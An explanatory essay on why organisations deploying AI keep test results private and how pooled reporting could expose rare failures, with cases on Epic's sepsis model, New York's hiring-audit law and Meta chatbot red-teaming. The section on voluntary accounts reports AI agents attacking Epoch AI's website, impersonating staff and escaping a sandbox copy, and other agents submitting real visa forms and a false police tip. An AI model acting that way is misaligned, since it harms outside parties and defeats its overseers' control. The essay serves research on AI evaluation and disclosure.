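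Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. Products that businesses buy to automate their work had the highest share of empty entries, at 69 of 104. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no internal safety results. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

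An empty entry means that the researchers found nothing, but the developer may well have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The products' documentation suggests that business buyers get assurances about security instead. HubSpot, for instance, lists security certifications and says that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but gives no method or results. Even if a security certificate shows that customer records are safe from intruders, it can't show whether an agent reads them correctly.

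The index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and agents limited to one field. That excludes the insurer's claims agent and most of the systems that hospitals and banks test privately. The index covers the best-known products, so the record for specialised ones is probably even less complete.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines reporting on the models that such agents run on. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scores each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, unequal performance between groups, and environmental cost. A score of 0 means that the source reported nothing on a subject, and 3 means that it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' work 2.64.

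The method probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so a study of bias was almost certain to score well on bias. They scored developers' reports on all seven subjects, including those a report never mentioned. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not the quality of the evaluation.

The trend within single companies doesn't have this problem and is more worrying. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2, but only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. In one of ten interviews with developers, an employee of a commercial developer said the company still considers bias but "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. This is some evidence that testing has moved out of public view, at least among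 the companies that build models, but it doesn't show how much testing they still do.

Outsiders have filled part of the gap, because anyone with access to a model can test it for bias. But they can't work out what it cost to train or how the company treated the workers who labelled its data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Deployers sometimes publish their test results, and the best-known case shows how much one hospital's test can add to public knowledge. Epic Systems sells electronic record software to many American hospitals. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using its model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, but little information about its accuracy was public, and no independent group had published a validation.

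Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, checked the model against their own records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

Researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, but the researchers found an AUC of 0.63.

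At the hospital's chosen alert level, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only about one in eight of these involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to look into thousands of false alarms to find them.

Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning can mean choosing a different alert level, which would trade missed cases against false alarms but leave the AUC at 0.63, because the AUC already takes every possible alert level into account. Retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could raise the AUC. Casey Ross of the health news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that Epic now advised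 hospitals to do this before using the model. Epic had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

That last change dealt with a basic fault. If an order for antibiotics raises a patient's score, the score may reflect what the doctor already suspects. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found that the Epic model's predictions were little better than chance when made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

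Michigan had switched off the alerts in April 2020, when Covid patients set off too many. Other hospitals kept using the model, and at least one found a benefit. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Patients whose alerts went to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. A model with a poor AUC can still help if the right people see its alerts and respond quickly, which only a test in a working hospital can show.

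The Michigan team published its definition of sepsis, the alert level and the counts, but no patient records. This is close to what Truong and colleagues recommend, with the scoring rule also made public. Other hospitals could use what was published to repeat the check on their own patients. But the study came out in June 2021, 20 months after the last hospital stay it covered, and hundreds of hospitals had the model during that time.

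## Why deployers keep their findings private

The public learned how the Epic sepsis model performed because academics at Michigan tested it, and academics advance their careers by publishing. An insurer's claims department has no such incentive and several reasons to keep its findings private. The reason matters because a firm that fears a lawsuit needs a different remedy from one that never found time to write a report.

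### A written finding can end up in court

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's testers write a memo about the six wrongful refusals, the agent goes live anyway, and a customer whose claim it wrongly refuses sues. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The memo would show that the insurer knew about the fault before the agent refused the claim, which could make an honest mistake look reckless and raise the damages. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the same problem for reports on AI incidents. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, so it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

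Law firms advise clients with this in mind. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that companies have outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of the bias audits they already hold. Legal privilege generally stops a court from making a client reveal confidential communications with its lawyers. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the customer could still demand the refusal letters. But privilege might hide the analysis that traced those letters to a missed endorsement, which is the part other insurers could learn from.

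A firm is in the most legal danger when it finds a fault and doesn't fix it. If the insurer had repaired the agent before launch, the memo would be evidence of care. Ignorance isn't a complete defence either, because a court may decide that the firm should have known. Some laws now let testing count in an employer's favour. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB5 allows courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge discrimination claims. The law's rules on hiring tools take effect in October 2027. It gives employers there a reason to test and keep good records, but they only need to produce those records if somebody sues.

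### Trade secrets and customers' files

People in the self-driving car industry see safety knowledge as giving their company an edge over rivals, according to an interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, published in April 2025 and summarised in *On closed-door AI safety research*. One interviewee described the data as "the new gold". Interviewees also worried that sharing data would reveal the inner workings of their systems.

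The essay is mainly about AI laboratories, and its author suspects that some of them withhold safety research for similar reasons. The author is tentative about this and thinks more ordinary reasons probably explain most of what the laboratories don't publish. For example, writing a good paper takes time, and many results seem too minor to write up.

Deployers have less to gain from keeping their findings private than car makers do, since insurers don't compete on the quality of their claims software the way car makers compete on crash safety. Still, if an insurer paid for a test and learned that claims agents overlook endorsements, publishing the result would give rivals that useful knowledge for free.

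Protecting customer data is a stronger reason for deployers to keep findings private, but it applies to less of what they find. The insurer can't publish 400 claim files, and even a short description of six burst pipes in one small town might identify the claimants. But other hospitals found the Michigan sepsis study useful without seeing any patient records. Privacy therefore explains why deployers withhold the test set, but not why they won't publish a sentence saying what went wrong.

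### What the contract allows

A vendor's contract may forbid customers from publishing test results. The practice is older than modern AI. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a database comparison in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle later barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies did the same. People in the industry call these terms DeWitt clauses.

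Some vendors instead set conditions on publication. In the early 2020s, Amazon's general terms for its cloud services let customers publish comparative tests if they also disclosed everything needed to repeat them. This seems a reasonable condition for a vendor worried about sloppy tests. A university could easily comply, but the insurer could not, because it would have to disclose the claim files used in its test.

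An ordinary confidentiality clause might have the same effect without mentioning tests, if it covers information about how the vendor's product performs. Such clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so they are less of an obstacle to a state examiner than to a researcher. The insurer also depends on the vendor for repairs and may not want to embarrass it.

It is unclear how common publication bans are in contracts for AI products. Large customers usually negotiate their own terms and keep them confidential, so the terms on a vendor's website may not apply to a bank or hospital. The evidence that contracts keep AI findings private is therefore weaker than the evidence about lawsuits.

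### The fault is fixed, so why tell anyone?

Once the insurer knows about the missed endorsements, it can solve its own problem by sending every claim that involves an endorsement to a human adjuster. Publishing the finding would take the testers' time, need a lawyer's approval and perhaps annoy the vendor. Nearly all the benefit would go to other insurers and their customers, who pay nothing for it. Economists call this a positive externality, and firms tend to produce too little of anything that has one.

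Something similar happened with the sepsis model. Michigan's study of the model's accuracy appeared 14 months after the hospital had switched off the alerts, even though Michigan had researchers who wanted to publish. During those months, other hospitals were still responding to the model's alerts.

A firm that hasn't fixed the fault has a different reason to stay silent, because admitting to an unsolved problem looks bad. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former policy researcher at OpenAI who said it was much harder to get approval to publish a problem without a solution. If deployers behave the same way, they will be too embarrassed to publish a fault before they fix it, and afterwards they will no longer think it worth the effort.

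When deployers keep minor faults private, it is probably more often because they have no reason to publish them than because they fear lawsuits. A deployer can lack a reason to publish even when it has no trade secret to protect and no lawyer has advised against it. For faults that could hurt many people, the legal risk is larger and may well be the deciding factor.

### Why outsiders can't read silence as bad news

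According to an old argument in economics, firms should end up disclosing their results even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), each showed that buyers can treat silence as a sign of a bad result, which pushes firms to disclose.

Imagine five insurers whose claims agents wrongly refuse 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the claims that have a relevant endorsement. Everyone knows that each insurer has measured its own rate, and anyone can check a published figure. If all five say nothing, customers will assume the average, 10%, so the insurers at 0% and 5% publish to show they are better. The average among the other three is now 15%, so the insurer at 10% publishes too. The remaining two average 17.5%, so the one at 15% also publishes. Only the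 worst insurer is then silent, and customers can infer that its rate is 20%.

The argument holds only if publishing is cheap, the figures are honest or checkable, and customers notice which insurers stay silent. Customers also have to know that every insurer has a result to publish. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that when investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, managers with bad news can keep it to themselves.

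In the insurance example, suppose 60 of 100 insurers have never tested their agents. The other 40 have, with eight at each of the five failure rates. The untested agents are no better or worse on average than the tested ones, so their average failure rate is also 10%. If the insurers at 15% and 20% stay silent, the silent group has 76 members, 60 untested and 16 with bad results, and its average failure rate is about 11.6%.

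Customers assume that an insurer that publishes nothing has an agent with the average failure rate for such insurers, which is 11.6%. An insurer whose agent fails 10% of the time therefore gains by publishing, while one whose agent fails 15% of the time would only look worse. So 24 insurers publish, and the 16 with the worst results don't. Customers can't tell those 16 from the 60 that have no results, so they treat an agent that fails 20% of the time as though it failed 11.6% of the time.

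Real deployers are closer to this second case. Many hospitals, for example, don't test their predictive models for bias, and some people who answered the 2024 survey for their hospital didn't know whether it had. A patient who finds no published bias test can't tell whether the hospital got a bad result or never tested.

### When a duty to publish stops the test

A law that makes firms publish their findings can lead them to test less. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that compulsory disclosure is better for any given amount of testing, because buyers can use the information. But firms have more reason to look for bad results if they may keep them private. The public may therefore end up worse off under compulsory disclosure than if firms could stay silent.

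Invented figures show how this could happen to the insurer. A test costs $50,000, and there is a 30% chance that the agent has a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost $100,000 and prevent a $1 million loss.

If the insurer doesn't test, its expected loss is 30% of $1 million, or $300,000. If it tests, it pays $50,000 and has a 30% chance of paying another $100,000 for the fix, for an average of $80,000. Testing therefore saves the insurer $220,000 on average, as long as the results stay private.

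Now suppose the law makes the insurer publish any flaw it finds, and publication costs it an amount P in lawsuits and lost customers. It pays P only if there is a flaw, so the test is now worth $220,000 − 0.3P, which reaches zero when P is about $733,000. If publication would cost $1 million, testing would leave the insurer $80,000 worse off on average, so it would not test. Any flaw would then stay in the agent undetected.

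The result depends on who bears the loss. The figures assume that the whole $1 million falls on the insurer, but some of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on a customer who can't repair the house and never finds out why. If the insurer bears only half the loss, a private test is worth $70,000 to it, and it won't test if publication would cost it more than about $233,000. If it bears less than about 27%, the test isn't worth paying for even if the findings stay completely private. In that case, a right to keep findings private doesn't help customers, and only a duty to test or a better way to claim compensation would.

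Polinsky and Shavell also found that compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless. The firm gains nothing by hiding the risk because it pays for the harm either way. This result depends on victims knowing who harmed them, and people refused by an AI system often don't.

Publishing can also bring benefits. If a clean result would win the insurer $200,000 of new business, the 70% chance of getting one adds $140,000 to the expected value of the test. The insurer would then keep testing as long as publishing a flaw cost less than $1.2 million. So a duty to publish discourages testing least in markets where customers notice and reward good results.

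### New York's audits of hiring tools

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can avoid having to disclose a risk by not testing for it. New York City has tried to prevent this by requiring employers to test as well as publish the results. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

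The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it posts the figure. But the posted figure could help anyone who wanted to sue the employer under anti-discrimination law.

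The law has a large gap because it applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. This means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this test, so two firms could use identical software and reach opposite answers.

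*Null Compliance* (2024) covers the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and others may still have been looking for an auditor. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there should have been one. This is Dye's problem in practice, and it arose under a law written to produce transparency. The findings are also limited because the sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell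 graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after somebody applies.

When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another firm said it complied by not using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. That may protect applicants in New York, but the law then produces no information about tools that people in other cities still face.

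The published audits had suspiciously good results, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues, in a companion study, that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that line. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. *Null Compliance* could not establish why, and the firm may have stopped using the tool.

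In the published audits, employers left out a fifth of the impact ratios because the city's rules let them exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups. A ratio based on a handful of applicants would be unreliable, but the exemption leaves some of the people most at risk with no information.

The penalties help explain why an employer might audit and then hide the result. A violation costs up to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. Under the earlier figures, if publishing a flaw would cost the firm $2 million, testing and publishing would leave it $380,000 worse off on average. Testing, fixing any flaw and posting nothing would cost slightly less, $327,500, even if the full fine were certain. If the city catches only one offender in 20, the expected fine falls to about $27,000, and the same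 choice is worth about $193,000 to the firm. The auditors' silent clients may have made a similar calculation, and *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise employers that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing evidence against themselves.

Enforcement was weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it, and those who tried may not have got through. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

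The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential breaches. These were unproven, but the gap is wide enough to show that publishing an audit achieves little if nobody qualified reads it.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a more aggressive leader. Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks about them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine has stressed enforcing existing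 laws, though the department must also divide its attention with pricing and subscriptions.

The duties to audit, publish and notify had not changed by August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt described them. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how automated employment tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create a city office with an online portal for complaints about AI. Connecticut borrowed the notices from New York's law but not the compulsory audit, so applicants there will learn that a tool exists but not how it treats people like them.

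Federal policy could also affect whether employers publish their audits. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) criticises the Trump administration for attacking disparate-impact law, which prohibits unjustified hiring practices that disadvantage a group, even unintentionally. Burrows chaired the federal agency that enforces this law. If federal enforcement fades, publishing an unfavourable audit becomes less risky, though private plaintiffs can still sue. More employers might then publish their results, but those results would have fewer consequences.

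### Court cases and leaks

Private results do sometimes reach the public against the firm's wishes. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over the dangers its platforms posed to children, and discovery forced the company to hand over internal documents. One was a report dated 6 June 2025 on tests of a chatbot product. Meta had used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* gives the failure rates presented in court:

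| Type of content | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who saw the documents as an expert witness, testified that the chatbots broke Meta's own content policies almost two-thirds of the time. The testers were deliberately trying to make the chatbots break those policies, so the rate depends on how hard they tried and doesn't mean that two-thirds of children's conversations went wrong. Meta responded that, because of the test results, it had not launched the product.

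In March 2026 the jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to Fortune (2026). The lawsuit was about the design of Meta's apps and its public statements on safety, so the penalty can't be attributed to the chatbot tests.

If Meta's account is right, the testing worked as it should, and the results still became evidence against the company. Other firms' lawyers may conclude that recording even a successful test is risky. The public learned just three percentages, over six months after the report, and only because a state had the resources to take a large company to trial. Few policyholders who were wrongly refused would have the resources to do that.

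Leaks are faster but even less complete. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September 2026 Axios scoop that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by AI models. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many tasks the models had carried out. The scoop was also about the laboratories, which many journalists cover closely. A reporter is much less likely to hear about an insurer's six refusal letters, or to find an editor who wants the story.

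### Voluntary accounts

Some organisations publish their failures without a court order. On 13 November 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each described how AI agents had tried to break into Epoch's website during one of Trajectory's tests.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory gave AI agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents went looking on Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist. They searched for hidden pages, tried to slip commands into the site's database and posed as named members of Epoch's staff. Trajectory then redirected them to a copy of the site on its own machines. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to it twice.

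Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory's account covers its own mistakes, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch also proposed that testing companies get consent from anyone whose systems a test might touch, monitor the test and report fully afterwards.

These accounts are more useful than a leaked percentage, because another testing company can use them to check whether its own agents could escape in the same way. No regulator had required either account. Neely argues that both organisations were honest because each was certain the other would publish, and concedes that both also had reputations to protect. Testing companies and research groups depend on their credibility for business, so they may benefit more from candour than a bank would.

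Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 fit the same pattern. According to Hoefer, one of its models was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised the delay.

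In each of these cases the agents had left traces on other people's computers, so the organisation responsible could not count on keeping the episode private. But outsiders don't always force an organisation to disclose what happened promptly. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the episode became public that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki.

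A deployer's failures are usually much easier to keep private. The insurer's six drafts exist only in its own test records. If the agent later refuses a real claim for the same reason, the customer is the only outsider who sees the letter, and has no way of knowing that other people received similar ones.

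## Rare failures that no single deployer can recognise

The insurer needed only 400 files to find the agent's fault because the agent failed on a fifth of the files where the fault could occur. Many dangerous failures are much rarer. Two hundred organisations could each test a system carefully without any of them recognising such a failure, even though their combined results would make it obvious.

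### Two hundred tests of one model

Suppose a language model mixes up two people's records once in 20,000 tasks on average, so that a hospital might give a patient the wrong drug or a bank might pay the wrong customer. Two hundred deployers use the model, and each tests it on 1,000 tasks. The chance of completing one task without this failure is 0.99995, so the chance of completing all 1,000 without it is 0.99995^1,000, or 95.1%. Each deployer therefore has a 4.9% chance of seeing the failure.

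About ten of the 200 deployers will see the failure once, and there is only about a one-in-five chance that any of them will see it twice. Each of those ten teams therefore has one strange result alongside 999 good ones, and can dismiss it as a fluke.

The other 190 have clean tests, but a clean test can't rule out a low failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications.

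A deployer that runs 1,000 tasks and sees no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which is 60 times the true rate. It would have to run about 60,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once.

Now suppose all 200 run no extra tests but send their existing results to a collector, a body that analyses reports from many organisations together. The collector has ten failures in 200,000 tasks, or 5 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 9.2. That range is still wide, but ten similar failures are hard to dismiss as flukes, and the collector can compare them to look for a cause.

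A deployer that ignores its one failure discards its most informative result. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares how much a clean test and a single failure should change a tester's mind. Suppose a deployer is unsure whether its failure rate is 5 per 100,000 tasks or half that. By Kaur's formulas, 1,000 clean tasks lower the odds of the higher rate by about 2.5%, while one failure in 1,000 tasks almost doubles them.

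For common failures, by contrast, a long clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. For example, a clean run of 520 tasks is better evidence than one failure for judging whether a model fails once in 100 tasks or once in 200. Kaur, who works at a security firm, checked eight published test suites and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

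### Missing reports and clean reports

The collector's estimate depends on every deployer sending in its results. If the collector instead hears only about failures, and from just 5% of the deployers that see one, it has a 61% chance of receiving no reports and a 30% chance of receiving exactly one, which it might dismiss just as the deployers did. To have a 90% chance of receiving at least two, it would need reports from about 40% of the deployers that saw the failure.

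Sharing only clean results is worse, because it creates false confidence. If the 190 deployers with clean tests pool their results, they have 190,000 tasks with no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate should be below about 1.6 per 100,000, but the true rate is three times that. The rule fails here because it assumes that any failures would have been in the data, and the deployers that saw failures are not included.

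If only clean results are pooled, they will look reassuring however dangerous the model is. If the model failed on average once in every 1,000 tasks, about 74 of the 200 deployers would still see no failures in their tests. Their combined results would suggest a failure rate below about 4 per 100,000, when the true rate was 100 per 100,000.

How much we can infer from reports of no failures therefore depends on how many organisations stay silent. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare, but the same answer from only 10% is much weaker evidence.

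If the collector knows that all 200 deployers ran the test, it can correct for those that stayed silent. At a failure rate of about 5.1 per 100,000, 95% of 1,000-task tests would be clean, so 190 clean tests out of 200 give an estimate almost exactly equal to the true rate. A simple yes or no from every deployer would therefore be more useful than detailed results from only the satisfied ones. But the correction doesn't work if some of the silent deployers never tested, and outsiders usually can't tell.

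### Failures that deployers have in common

The calculation assumes that all 200 deployers face the same risk. This is most plausible when the fault lies in a model they share. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault in one of those families could affect hospitals, banks and insurers that have nothing else in common.

Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, whoever made them. Errors in the answer key may explain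 part of this, because two good models that agreed on the right answer would then both be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were errors, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on another model to select them.

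Programs written by AI show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program, and found that many versions failed in the same way. They were repeating a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in that experiment, programs people had written separately failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because programmers with similar training misread an unclear specification in similar ways.

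None of these studies measured rare, dangerous failures in deployers' own systems. But they suggest that a collector should look for the same failure across different models, and that an insurer shouldn't assume a fault is irrelevant just because it was found in another developer's model.

### Failures specific to one workflow

Pooling helps much less when a failure comes from the way a deployer has set up its own system. Suppose ten of the 200 deployers have connected the model to their records badly. Their agents mix up two people once in 1,000 tasks, and the other 190 deployers' agents never do. The collector would still expect ten failures in 200,000 tasks, but the average of 5 per 100,000 would be too high for the 190 and 20 times too low for the ten. Each of the ten can estimate its own rate only by running more tests itself.

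The collector can sometimes tell the two situations apart by checking whether any deployer has seen the failure more than once. If the risk is concentrated in ten deployers, two or three of them will probably have seen it more than once, which almost never happens when the risk is spread evenly. The collector therefore needs to know which failures came from the same organisation, but not the organisation's name.

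Many failures will fall between these extremes, because a fault in a shared model may appear much more often in some workflows than in others. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two hospitals that use the same model with different instructions could therefore have very different failure rates.

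### Other weak points in the calculation

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical limits on an agent's risk depend on assumptions that audits don't test. One such assumption is that all deployers count the same thing. If half of them treat a mix-up as a clerical error and don't record it, the collector will receive reports of about five failures instead of ten and halve its estimate. Drug safety researchers have a similar problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains that when doctors apply inconsistent criteria for liver damage, a study can miss a real link between a drug and the damage.

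Test cases are also not a random sample of real work. Some deployers test mostly routine cases and others seek out difficult ones, so combining their results can make the better of two versions of a model look worse. Suppose a new version fails half as often as the old one, both on simple tasks (1 per 100,000 instead of 2) and on complex tasks (10 instead of 20). If 90% of the old version's tests were simple and 90% of the new version's were complex, the combined rates would be 3.8 per 100,000 for the old version and 9.1 for the new, making the new version look more than twice as bad. Hammad and colleagues describe this problem, known as Simpson's paradox, in combined drug trials. To avoid it, results have to be compared within each type of task, so deployers have to report which types they tested.

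Models also change while deployers are testing them. If the 200 tests were spread evenly over four versions, each version would be tested on only 50,000 tasks and would fail 2.5 times on average. For any one version, there would be a 29% chance that the collector saw at most one failure.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made the company's coding agent work worse. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. One was a bug that made the agent keep losing its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test failed to catch it. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish users' complaints from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the problems itself. It says users who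 sent in reports or posted specific examples enabled it to find and fix the problems.

Many people noticed these drops in quality, so we can learn little from the case about rare dangers. But it shows how reports from many users can reveal a fault that a developer's own tests missed, if those reports all reach someone who can investigate.

### Failures in everyday use

Heavy use may expose a rare failure without deployers pooling their results. If each of the 200 deployers gives the model 1,000 real tasks a day, each will meet the mix-up about 18 times a year. A deployer that handles 1,000 tasks a month will meet it about once every 20 months. Small deployers therefore have the most to gain from other organisations' results.

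But staff may encounter a failure without recognising it. A nurse who corrects a wrong name in a draft may not think of it as a finding. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that organisations come to treat plausible-looking errors as part of normal work, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct people's excessive trust in a system. They offer no new data on how often this happens. Even if staff do recognise a failure, such as a wrong drug, they do so only after it has had a chance to hurt someone.

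### Getting more from a small test

A deployer that can't share its results may learn more from its own test cases by running each one many times. A language model's answers vary, so a case that went well once may go badly on the hundredth try. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when each was tried once, but to 74% at least once when each was tried 10,000 times.

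Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such repeats to forecast failures that a test has not produced. They estimate the chance that each request leads to a bad answer, fit a line through the ten highest estimates on a suitable scale, and extend it to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts with that accuracy can warn a deployer of trouble, but they are too rough to show that a system is safe. They also assume that real requests resemble the test requests.

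Other methods are more efficient but need access to the model's inner workings. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often. To estimate the original model's failure rate, they then weight each bad answer down by how much likelier the altered copy was to produce it. They can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and use more of their computing on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. They describe research on rare failures in language models as at an early stage. An insurer that rents a closed model can't use either technique as designed, though the model's developer could.

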